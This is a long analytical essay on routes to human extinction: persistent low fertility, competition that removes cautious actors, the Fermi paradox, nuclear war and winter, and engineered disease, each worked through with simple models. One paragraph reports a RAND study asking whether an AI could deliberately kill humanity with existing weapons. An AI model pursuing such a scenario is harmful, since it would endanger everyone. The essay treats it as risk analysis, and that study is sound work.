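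### The economic case

In the economic argument, people could bring about extinction without wanting it or even thinking about it. Suppose that a couple values another child at 80 but would have to give up 100 in money, time and career. The child's future work, taxes and ideas would be worth 50 to everyone else. The couple decides not to have the child, although doing so would have left people as a whole 30 better off. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, describe depopulation as a possible externality of this kind, in which no family or country has an incentive to solve the shared problem. A subsidy of 25 would change this couple's mind and still leave everyone else better off.

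The argument depends on children benefiting other people on balance. Hardin thought the opposite, because each child uses shared resources. Geruso and Spears argue that larger populations tend to be richer per person, since they allow more specialisation and innovation and spread fixed costs over more people. If the benefits and harms to others cancelled out, couples might still want fewer than two children, but the resulting low fertility would not be a collective action trap.

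Small changes in family size have large effects on the average number of children per woman. In an example from Geruso and Spears, of nine women, one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three, for an average of 1.67. If three of the mothers had one child fewer, the average would drop to 1.33. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conjecture in *Terra Incognita* that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They propose this partly because none of the usual explanations fits the pattern across countries.

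### Current fertility

The fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, because slightly more boys than girls are born and not every girl lives to have children. The United Nations puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. About two-thirds of people live in countries with a rate below two, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026).

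The world population is still rising because past growth left many people of childbearing age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that it will peak this century, and its press release puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) reported in August 2026 that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056. They think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, which is slightly above 2.1 children per woman worldwide because death rates are higher in some countries. But estimates for the year it fell below replacement differ by only a few hundredths of a child, according to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*.

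### From eight billion to ten thousand

Suppose that every woman has 1.5 children on average, that replacement is 2.1 and that a generation lasts 30 years. Death rates stay constant, and the mix of ages has already settled. Each generation is then 1.5/2.1, or 71%, as large as the one before. The number of generations needed to go from eight billion people to ten thousand is

ln(8,000,000,000/10,000) / ln(2.1/1.5) = 13.59/0.336 ≈ 40.4,

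which is about 1,210 years. The table gives the result for other fertility rates, with examples from Geruso and Spears of places that had roughly these rates in the early 2020s.

| Children per woman | Example | Population after 300 years | Years until below 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 1.7 billion | 2,650 |
| 1.66 | United States | 760 million | 1,730 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 280 million | 1,210 |
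| 1.2 | East Asia | 30 million | 730 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 5 million | 550 |

Geruso and Spears's more detailed projections, which follow each age group, give a similar result. With fertility at 1.5, yearly births fall below 20 million in 2275 and below 10 million in 2345. If the population halved every 70 years, as births do over that period, it would fall from eight billion to ten thousand in about 1,370 years.

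If a population of ten thousand kept halving every 70 years, it would take another 930 years to reach the last person, and the people of Rapa Nui recovered from a population of about 110. But chance matters more in small populations. Fortune (2025) reports a study by researchers in Japan that found a population needs 2.7 children per woman to reliably avoid extinction in the long run, though this figure is a poor guide to large populations. If women have 1.05 surviving daughters on average, with random variation, a single woman's female line has about a 9% chance of lasting indefinitely, but the chance that a hundred such lines all die out is about 0.005%.

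The bigger question is whether fertility would stay low as the population shrank. Geruso and Spears see no force that would push it back to two children per woman, and they told Down To Earth that there is no reason to expect an automatic reversal. That is a fair reading of the evidence so far, but all of it comes from large, modern societies. If large organisations and long careers are what make people give up so much to have children, a population of ten thousand would probably not have that problem, and it might not have reliable contraception either.

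Geruso and Spears worry that a much smaller population could be more vulnerable to some other disaster, though they don't expect the decline itself to continue to the last couple. In an extract on Literary Hub from their book *After the Spike* (2025), they calculate that at 1.6 children per couple, a peak population of 10 billion could fall below 2 billion within 300 years. They estimate that the world last had as few as 10 million births a year around 800 BCE. People survived then, but they didn't depend on complex industries that might need a large workforce.

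### The evolutionary reply

If some people inherit a tendency to have larger families, their descendants should make up a growing share of the population. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds this effect to the United Nations' forecasting method, using the heritability of fertility, which is the share of the variation in family size that is due to genetic differences. Most estimates for modern populations are between 0.2 and 0.4. In Danish twins, heritability was close to zero before birth rates fell and as high as 0.5 while they were falling, perhaps because preferences affect family size more when people can control it.

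Collins and Page take a heritability h² of 0.3. Let f be the average number of children per woman, and θ the average number of children in the family that a randomly chosen child comes from. θ is larger than f because big families supply more of the children. From one generation to the next, fertility changes by

h² × (θ − f).

They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ is always f + 1. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever its current level, and a population at 1.5 would return to 2.1 in two generations.

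Collins and Page project that world fertility will be 2.21 at the end of the century when they account for the inheritance of fertility, compared with 1.82 when they don't, and that the population in 2100 will be 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. This assumes that no new influence pushes fertility down, but they acknowledge that one might, such as new medical technology or virtual reality.

So far, other influences have been stronger. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for about 50 years, over which the formula gives an increase of half a child per woman. Yet Japanese women who have finished having children have had about 1.4 on average. This shows that the formula is a bad forecast on its own, but it is consistent with fertility being heritable, because heritability concerns differences between people, and a change in society can reduce everyone's fertility at once. In a comment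 on Overcoming Bias, one of the paper's authors called it a fair question whether fertility will rebound above replacement, and described heritability as a force acting against the decline.

### Children who don't follow their parents

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, point out that inheritance may be too weak to restore growth. Suppose that women in a high-fertility group have F surviving daughters each, and that a share p of the daughters keep the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

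p × F < 1.

If replacement is 2.1 children per woman, a group in which women have six children has to keep 35% of each generation to maintain its numbers. With four children it has to keep 53%, and with 2.5 it has to keep 84%.

Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters move in both directions between a high-fertility and a low-fertility group. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom stay in the group. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, 25% of whom join the high-fertility group. The total population declines by about 1.3% per generation. It would grow if the high-fertility group kept 82% of its daughters. The example shows that inheritance doesn't guarantee growth, but not that decline is likely.

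Their evidence that decline is likely comes from trends in fertility and religion. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 subgroups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in towns. Among both religious and non-religious Americans, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children on average than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. If even the most fertile groups end up below replacement, every group will shrink, and inheritance can only affect which one shrinks most slowly.

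Geruso and Spears add that completed fertility, the average number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with good records and has not returned to two in any of them. They also cite Tom Vogl's estimate that differences in fertility between families raise the average by only about 4% in low-fertility populations, which would lift an average of 1.5 to 1.56.

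This is good evidence against a quick recovery like the one in Collins and Page's formula, but much weaker evidence about the next 40 generations. The count of 27 countries starts with women born in 1950, so it covers little more than one generation. A small group can grow enormously in ten. Suppose a group of one million has four children per woman, 80% of whom stay in the group, while everyone else has 1.5. World population then falls from eight billion to about 350 million over 330 years before the group and its descendants make it grow again. A simulation by Warren, which Geruso and Spears cite, suggests that such a group would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. In either case, the group would grow soon enough to prevent extinction.

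In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa also find extinction unlikely, even if fertility stays below replacement in every country. In their model, calibrated to American and world data, groups with high fertility and high retention grow until they make the total population grow.

### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful number is p × F for the groups with the highest fertility, measured over several generations and including the people who leave. Low fertility can cause extinction only if p × F falls below one in every group and stays there. Researchers would also need to know whether retention falls as a group grows, since a small community may keep its children more easily than one of several hundred million.

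Genes require a different measurement, because a child who leaves a religious community still carries the parents' genes. Researchers could test whether the genetic differences associated with large families in one generation are still associated with them in the next, after habits have changed. Selection can accumulate if they are, but it keeps starting over if each new way of life favours different genes. Even a gene that spreads steadily cannot save a population unless its carriers have more than enough children to replace themselves.

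Both kinds of study should use completed fertility, the number of children women have over their lives, instead of yearly birth rates. Geruso and Spears note that policies to encourage births can have large effects on yearly rates but little effect on completed fertility.

### Selection for or against rational agents

Selection acts against low fertility, because people who inherit a preference for small families leave fewer descendants. This differs from evolutionary suicide, in which selection drives a population towards extinction. Low fertility can persist only if other influences, such as learned habits and the cost of raising children, keep outweighing selection against it.

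Selection does not work against rationality itself. A couple who want five children and plan carefully for them are as rational as a couple who want none. Rational people would be at a disadvantage if most large families were unplanned, but better contraception makes unplanned births rarer, so family size depends more on the desire for children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women, and they expect more educated people to have more children than less educated people in the same country. This counts against the idea that low fertility is steadily removing people who reason well.

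Earlier selection helped create this situation by producing people who wanted sex, comfort and status, which used to lead to children, and who were clever enough to get these things without having children. In that limited sense, selection for capable agents has led to choices that may shrink the population. But those choices would end the species only if they prevailed in every community for dozens of generations, while anyone who wanted a large family remained free to have one.

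## Does competition remove those who care about the survival of all?

Selection works against people who want few children. Some writers argue that it also works against people, companies and governments that make sacrifices to protect everyone. If these writers are right, the members who would have saved a species could be gone long before the danger arrives.

### The argument

Yudkowsky's Frodo gene, which disappears because its carriers die saving everyone, is the genetic version of this idea. The same 2007 essay on Read the Sequences also describes a gene for perfect DNA copying, which would spread because most mutations harm the animal that has them. In a sexual species, its carriers could still acquire useful mutations by interbreeding with animals that mutate. The mutating animals would suffer all the harm and share the benefit, so they would die out. The species would then have no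 new variation to help it adapt when an ice age came. The example is hypothetical, since no known organism copies its DNA perfectly.

Rönn extends the reasoning to societies in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, which uses the term "Darwinian demons" for selection pressures that reward short-sighted behaviour and so lead to widespread harm. They can act on companies, countries and anything else that varies, does better or worse because of its differences, and passes on what worked. Rönn's main examples are two arms races. In one, societies that exploit nature ruthlessly become more powerful than those that don't. In the other, competition for resources rewards countries for building ever deadlier weapons.

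*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an early 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes furthest, arguing that extinction is the default outcome for any civilisation. In its example, there is excellent evidence that Cthulhu, a monster from horror fiction, will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable amount on stopping it. The essay predicts that they would almost certainly fail to stop it, because a leader who pays for the defence has less to spend on growth, weapons or popular programmes than a rival who doesn't. It also says that the full model "can easily be wrong".

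Together, these arguments rest on four premises:

1. Protecting the species costs the protector something now.
2. Rivals who pay nothing benefit just as much.
3. Those who don't pay therefore gain wealth and power until they make the decisions.
4. Extinction happens only once, so nobody can learn from it.

The 200 agents in the earlier illustration refused to contribute to protection because each would have lost more than it gained. Here, even agents who contribute gladly make no lasting difference, because they lose their influence to those who don't.

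### How quickly the payers fall behind

Paying for protection is a disadvantage, but may be a small one. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes and one spends 1% of its income every year on protection. If this doesn't affect growth, that country always has 99% as much left over as its rival. If it slows growth from 3% a year to 2.9%, the country's income after 200 years is 82% of its rival's. If it slows growth to 2%, the country's income is 14% of its rival's. Competition therefore removes those who pay for protection only if paying slows their growth substantially, or if a small disadvantage can decide a war or an election.

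Many countries now survive despite choices that hold them back. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of countries restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi attributes this partly to the speed of technological change, which leaves selection little time to act before the conditions for success change again. Countries might no longer survive such choices if growth stopped and population caught up with resources, because people struggling to survive would have little to spare for anything else.

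Patience can also help those who pay. An economy that grows at 3% a year is 84 times as large after 150 years, so a defence against Cthulhu that would take 10% of a year's income today would take about 0.12% then. A commenter on *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* similarly argues that a civilisation that spends a constant share of its resources on safety spends more as it gets richer. According to the essay, however, competition would reduce that share.

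Assadi describes a related strategy in which groups whose values put them at a disadvantage compete as hard as everyone else until rivals no longer threaten them, and then act on their values. But a group can put off protection this way only if the danger doesn't come first, and most dangers, unlike Cthulhu, have no known date. Long competition may also change what the group wants.

### Protection that pays for itself

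A protective measure spreads without altruism if it brings its provider a large enough private benefit. Commenters on *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* point out that groups that prepare for pandemics suffer less from them, and that research into a distant threat may produce profitable technologies. One adds that unrestricted military competition would give every side a reason to build nuclear bunkers and defences against biological weapons. The same commenter finds it odd that the essay assumes both near-perfect competition and that everyone has a button that ends the universe, since most weapons harm their targets more than their users. The author replied that such buttons will probably become more common as technology advances.

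Rivals who contribute nothing to the survival of all may also benefit less than those who contribute, because groups can punish them. The Montreal Protocol punished countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them. Bodies also restrain their own cells. A cancer cell outgrows its neighbours until it kills the body they all live in, and Read the Sequences explains that multicellular organisms can exist only because they have evolved powerful ways to suppress such competition.

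Rönn, in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls selection pressures that favour cooperation "Darwinian angels" and finds them throughout the history of life. One early example involves RNA, which carries genetic information as DNA does. Short strands copy themselves faster than long ones, so competition can reduce them to as few as 218 units, too few to encode anything useful. Rönn suggests that fatty membranes solved this problem by protecting longer strands. A strand inside a membrane depends on the others there, so a fast copier that ruins its own compartment loses to compartments whose contents work together.

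This solution requires many compartments, some of which can fail while others survive, but humanity has only one planet. Rönn's table of past transitions lists a cooperative adaptation for every level from molecules to tribes, but for nations and cultures today it shows only a question mark.

### Learning without dying out

People can learn from smaller disasters, though not from their own extinction. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* accepts that selection favours preparation if disasters are frequent and mild enough, as infections are for immune systems. It considers the range of such disasters narrow, and a simple calculation shows what determines its width.

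Suppose preparation lowers a society's annual growth by about one percentage point, and a disaster comes every 50 years. After 50 years, the prepared society is about 60% as large as an unprepared one that started at the same size. If the disaster spares the prepared society, it ends up larger when the unprepared one loses more than about 40%. If the disaster comes only every 500 years, the prepared society has shrunk to 0.7% of the other's size, so the unprepared one has to lose more than 99.3%. But if preparation lowers growth by only a tenth of a point, the required loss is about 40% even at 500 years. Precautions that slow growth only slightly can therefore survive long quiet periods, while those that slow it more need frequent disasters.

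Commenters on the essay disagree about whether such selection has acted on human societies. One argues that tribes and nations have always died out when their members put short-term gains first. Another thinks there have been too few societies for this selection to matter much. A third replies that it doesn't require many, because people can copy their neighbours' successful habits and learn from neighbours who have disappeared. This reply is the stronger argument, since one well-understood failure can change the behaviour of many societies within a generation.

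The Russian invasion of Ukraine is the essay's example of a threat that left time to learn. The author thinks people who wanted Ukraine to prepare had mostly lost out to people indifferent to the danger. Ukraine survived because the first attack failed, and it then reorganised for defence.

Experience of one danger may not prepare anyone for another. One commenter asks whether a meteorite would lead medieval societies to build meteorite-proof castles, and answers that it wouldn't if it killed everyone. But people can discover some dangers without learning from survivors, as when astronomers calculate in advance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. People could then prepare without first experiencing an impact, though they would still have to decide who pays for the defence.

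*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* says the best argument against it is based on foresight. Almost any goal requires staying alive, so sufficiently intelligent agents should want to survive whatever else they want, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The essay replies that a species builds a civilisation as soon as it is barely clever enough to do so, and may become dangerous before it becomes wise. It adds that those who understand the danger but do nothing about it still outcompete those who act. This second reply depends on the premise that acting on the danger means losing power. If acting takes few resources, those who act can keep their influence.

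### Three ways to limit competition

Assadi asks whether people will choose the long-run future or competition will determine it. In what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main precedent is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers.

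Farming made humanity more numerous, so this precedent shows that competition can override people's wishes, not that it leads to extinction. Assadi likewise treats an evolutionary future as something that could happen if humanity survives. But anything that stopped competition from determining the future might also keep cautious people in power, and Assadi identifies three things that could stop it.

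A world government could ban practices that are profitable but dangerous. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might break up or become a tyranny that lasts unusually long because it has no rivals. Its mistakes could also lead to extinction because they would affect everyone, as happens when rational agents all take the same gamble.

Strong coordination among many states or groups could have the same effect without a central power. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. States find it harder to bind one another, but Assadi mentions a proposal that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose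 if they broke the treaty.

The remaining possibility is that defence becomes much easier than attack. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't cross the ocean to reach them. A society this secure could spend what it liked on safety without fear of conquest. But its careless neighbours could still cause a disaster that reached the whole planet and drove the species extinct.

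Assadi assumes that competition will set the future if all three are absent, which gives a lower bound on the probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi does not propose figures for the three probabilities, but if each were 70%, the bound would be 34%. The bound, which is not a probability of extinction, is conditional on humanity's survival, so a 10% chance of earlier extinction would reduce it to 31%.

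### A small risk, repeated

Even a civilisation that keeps its cautious members has to survive every century. With a constant 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is 0.99ⁿ. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* uses this example to argue that almost any constant risk eventually leads to extinction. The result changes if the risk falls over time. In each row below, the risk in the first century is 1%.

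| Risk in later centuries | Survival for 1,000 years | For 10,000 years | For 100,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Falls by 1% of itself each century | 91% | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls by 10% of itself each century | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Halves each century | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Is 1%/n in century n | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0 |

If no single century is certain to be fatal, the chance of surviving forever is above zero when the risks of all the centuries add up to a finite number. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each century, the total is 2%. If the risk in century n is 1%/n, the total is infinite, but it grows so slowly that the chance of survival stays above one half for about 10³⁰ centuries. The risk therefore has to keep falling, but it doesn't have to fall fast.

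The essay identifies no reliable way to achieve this. Rapid technological progress creates new dangers, stopping it leaves people exposed to asteroids and a brightening sun, and slow progress isn't necessarily directed towards safety. One commenter expects the risk to become low anyway once a civilisation has developed every technology it can, or once a competent world authority exists. Both are guesses about conditions in the distant future, and the answer depends much more on them than on the arithmetic.

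The essay also argues that fluctuations make survival harder. If a civilisation's strength grows at an average rate μ, with standard deviation σ, its typical long-run growth rate in the simplest model is

μ − σ²/2.

With μ at 5% a year and σ at 40%, this is −3%. Extreme shocks lower it further. The same effect ruined the animals that always nested in the valley. But the essay concedes that the argument, taken literally, implies that every species that has ever lived was doomed, so something must correct for bad shocks. One correction is that survivors of a disaster often have more land and food per head, so their numbers can recover.

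### What survival so far can show

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been a constant 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in ten trillion. Our survival may not show that the risk was far lower, though, because people could only ask about it if their ancestors had survived.

Rönn illustrates the problem with 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In every generation, a sixth of the population is born with a "kamikaze gene" that leads to the exhaustion of all resources. After 126 generations, only one room still has life. These numbers are consistent if the gene ends life in one in six of the remaining rooms each generation, since 10 billion × (5/6)¹²⁶ is about 1. The people in the last room know of 126 generations without a disaster and may conclude that their world is safe.

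A commenter on *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* gives a partial answer. Humans may have to survive for anyone to ask the question, but most other animals, organisations and nations could have destroyed themselves and still left someone to notice. Their histories can therefore show how often self-destruction happens on a small scale, but not how often it destroys a whole planet, because nobody would be left to record such a case.

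Rönn looks for near misses in the fossil record. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, which poisoned many organisms that weren't used to it. Rönn lists five later episodes in which living things may have helped cause mass extinctions. These cases show that life can damage the conditions for life, but they are not clear cases of self-extinction, since the cyanobacteria mainly poisoned others and still exist. Rönn also acknowledges the strong counterargument that one self-destructive type is unlikely to kill everything when life is diverse enough.

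Alexey Turchin examines the same bias, known as the anthropic shadow, in estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable. Turchin finds that the effect is fairly modest and leaves at least millions of habitable years. However, the bias could hide a catastrophe that is long overdue and that a small human action might set off. A long record of survival is thus weak evidence about the risks of new technologies, because observers see only the histories that produced them and because nobody had those technologies for most of that time.

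### The silent sky

Other civilisations would be better evidence, but nobody has found any. The economist Robin Hanson argued that something must stop dead matter from developing into life that spreads across the galaxy. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) defines this obstacle, the filter, as an extremely improbable evolutionary step. Hanson listed nine steps, the last of which is spreading through the galaxy. If the improbable step is an early one, such as the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it is the last, most civilisations like ours never spread, perhaps because they destroy themselves.

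*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) explains that, by Hanson's logic, finding ancient life on Mars would rule out many early steps as the filter and make it more likely that a filter still lies ahead of humanity. Evidence that intelligence evolves easily would have a similar effect. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes one view of this kind, in which humans appeared when they did because the global environment only then became suitable, not because of a series of unlikely accidents.

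Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, reply that an empty sky needs no special explanation. People expect to find other civilisations because they multiply single best guesses about how often planets form, life begins and intelligence evolves. In a toy example, nine such factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation per star, or an expected 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if the factors vary over their whole range, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21.45%, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

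Sandberg and colleagues then combined published estimates of the real factors at random. The results imply about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. They also reviewed the science themselves and found much greater uncertainty about the origin of life, where reasonable estimates differ by a factor of at least 10²⁰⁰, while estimates of how long civilisations last differ by a factor of only about 10⁸. They conclude that the silence is not a good reason to be pessimistic about human survival.

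The silence is some evidence that civilisations almost always destroy themselves, but very little for anyone who already thinks that civilisations are probably rare. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to self-destruction and, independently, a 50% probability to civilisations being too rare to be noticed. If either would explain the silence and nothing else would, observing it raises the probability of self-destruction from 10% to 18%. If the probability of rarity had been 90%, the probability of self-destruction would rise only to 11%. If the discovery of independent life on Mars had first cut the probability of rarity to 10%, the probability of self-destruction would rise to 53%.

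Any explanation based on self-destruction also has to apply almost without exception. If 99% of a million civilisations destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes that intelligent species everywhere gradually stop having enough children. To explain the silence, this would have to happen in nearly every group of nearly every species. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests instead that rich, safe societies become more cooperative and gain little from colonising entire galaxies. This explanation doesn't involve extinction, but a few ambitious exceptions would undermine it too.

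Competition is a particularly awkward explanation for the silence because it also rewards expansion. Rönn argues that colonising the galaxy first could be a dominant strategy, and one of Assadi's evolutionary futures is a universe full of agents that care mainly about claiming more space. Such agents might no longer care about one another's survival, but they would occupy so many star systems that few disasters could kill them all.

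## Nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change as routes to human extinction

People already have technologies that could kill billions, but killing everyone would be much harder, because humans live in almost every environment on land. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of the research, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone and leave the rest unable to support themselves or have children. The review finds strong reasons to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, but finds it unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

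### One bad actor, two rivals or many ordinary people

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He sorts such technologies by who would have to act to cause the destruction. Engineered disease could let one small group cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons can give two rivals a reason to attack each other. Greenhouse gases come from many people who each do a little damage. He defines this devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, and either could leave billions of people alive.

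In one of Bostrom's examples, however, nobody would survive. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But suppose the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, and settling the question would have taken ten more years. American leaders might still have gone ahead because they feared Germany would get the bomb first.

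Suppose a leader values survival at 1,000 and would lose 100 if only the rival had the bomb. Testing carries a 1% risk of extinction, so it loses 10 on average. If the leader holds back, there is a probability q that the rival tests instead, which carries the same risk and, if the world survives, the loss of 100. Holding back therefore loses 109q on average, so testing is better if q is above about 9%. Two leaders who suspected each other this much would both race to test, even though each would prefer that nobody did.

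### Nuclear weapons and the first strike

Nuclear rivals face a security dilemma, in which whatever one state does to protect itself makes the other less safe. Bostrom's example is hardened missile silos. A state with enough of them can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but it may also have enough missiles to destroy its rival's in a surprise attack, which gives the rival reason to build more too. The American and Soviet arsenals together peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

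The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains that under deterrence, each side tries to have enough weapons to discourage a first strike with the threat of retaliation. This works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had reasonably secure weapons, and missiles on submarines were especially hard to destroy.

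A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a leader loses nothing if neither side attacks, 100 by waiting while the rival attacks, and S by striking first. If the leader thinks the rival will attack with probability p, waiting loses 100p on average, so striking is better when

p > S/100.

If retaliation would destroy almost everything the attacker has, S might be 95, and the leader would strike only if the chance of an incoming attack seemed higher than 95%. If a first strike would disarm the rival, S might be 20, and a chance above 20% would be enough. Each leader also knows that the other is making this calculation, so fear of being attacked can lead either of them to strike first.

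A leader who is sure that the rival will wait does best to wait too, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Peace and war are both Nash equilibria, and which one results depends on whether the leaders trust each other to wait. Technology can make that trust harder to sustain. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which both sides could easily track submarines and neither could detect a missile launch. In the model, S would then be much lower.

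The climate may raise S again, because smoke from an enemy's burning cities could ruin the attacker's own harvests even if the enemy never fired back. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes this idea, which supporters call self-assured destruction. It deters only leaders who believe it, and Cold War planners largely ignored it. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department's models still cover only immediate effects such as blast and some fallout. It also notes that New START, the last treaty limiting the largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no replacement in prospect.

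### Nuclear winter

Smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight for years if it reached the stratosphere, where little rain would wash it out. In the largest case that Robock and colleagues describe, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of black smoke there, and about 6 billion people die of famine. Smaller wars could threaten 1 to 2 billion people with famine. Even 5 million tonnes of smoke would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year.

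The figure of 6 billion assumes that international trade in food stops, and that each country feeds as many people as it can well enough to stay active and lets the rest starve. The calculation leaves out fallout, wrecked transport and fertiliser shortages, all of which would raise the toll. But *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites modelling in which continued trade, food aid and rapid adaptation could prevent many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them.

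Scientists also disagree about how much smoke would rise so high. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at American weapons laboratories expect much less. Ross attributes this partly to the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons. That interest is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about how cities burn. The National Academies' report gives no death toll, because uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the response of food markets. It finds that countries would more plausibly use about half their arsenals than the full arsenals assumed in some earlier studies. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

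Even 6 billion deaths would leave about 2 billion people alive. Famine also becomes less severe as people die, because fewer people share the remaining food. If harvests fell by 90%, the remaining 10% could still support roughly 800 million people, provided that it reached them.

Some countries would also suffer much less than others. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) finds that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably feed themselves. Boyd and Wilson compared 38 island countries on 13 factors and expect pockets of survivors around the world even in the most severe scenario, according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand 'best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse'* (2023). But New Zealand relies on trade, has weak points in its energy supply and can't make some essential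 components, so its society could collapse quickly even if it had enough food, though many people would survive.

Michael Vermeer's team at the research organisation RAND asked whether an AI could deliberately wipe out humanity using existing dangers. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer similarly concludes that launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would most likely not kill everyone. The explosions would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

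### Engineered disease

A handful of people could start an engineered pandemic. Bostrom imagines a team of five with modest skills working for a year. If such a team could build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would still escape destruction. But if it could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few more years, because sooner or later some team would make and release one.

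The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse. If a million people could release the pathogen and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 63%. If only a thousand people could, the chance would be 0.1%. Bostrom therefore suggests limiting access, for instance by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

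The people who release such a pathogen may have very unusual goals, so this danger exists even if most people's best choices don't lead to disaster. Ordinary self-interest still affects prevention, because a country that regulates its laboratories strictly bears the whole burden while every other country shares the safety. One careless country can also undo the work of the rest. Governments may want biological weapons themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention bans them, but leading states have run large programmes in the past, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks some could conceivably be doing so secretly now.

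Very few groups would want a disease that killed everyone, including themselves. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to turn anthrax into a weapon, intended to spare its several thousand members. However, a pathogen could escape by accident or spread further than its makers intended.

Whether anyone survived would depend heavily on how people behaved as others died. Suppose that each infected person at first infects R others and that everyone infected dies. If meetings become rarer as the population shrinks, the standard model of an epidemic gives the share s who are never infected as

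s = e^(−R(1 − s)).

With R = 3, about 6% of people escape infection, or 480 million out of eight billion, and with R = 10, about 360,000 people do. The formula assumes that the whole world mixes freely and nobody takes precautions, so the real number would probably be higher. But if survivors crowded together and kept meeting as many people as before, nobody would be left under the same model. Isolation is therefore the main obstacle to extinction by disease.

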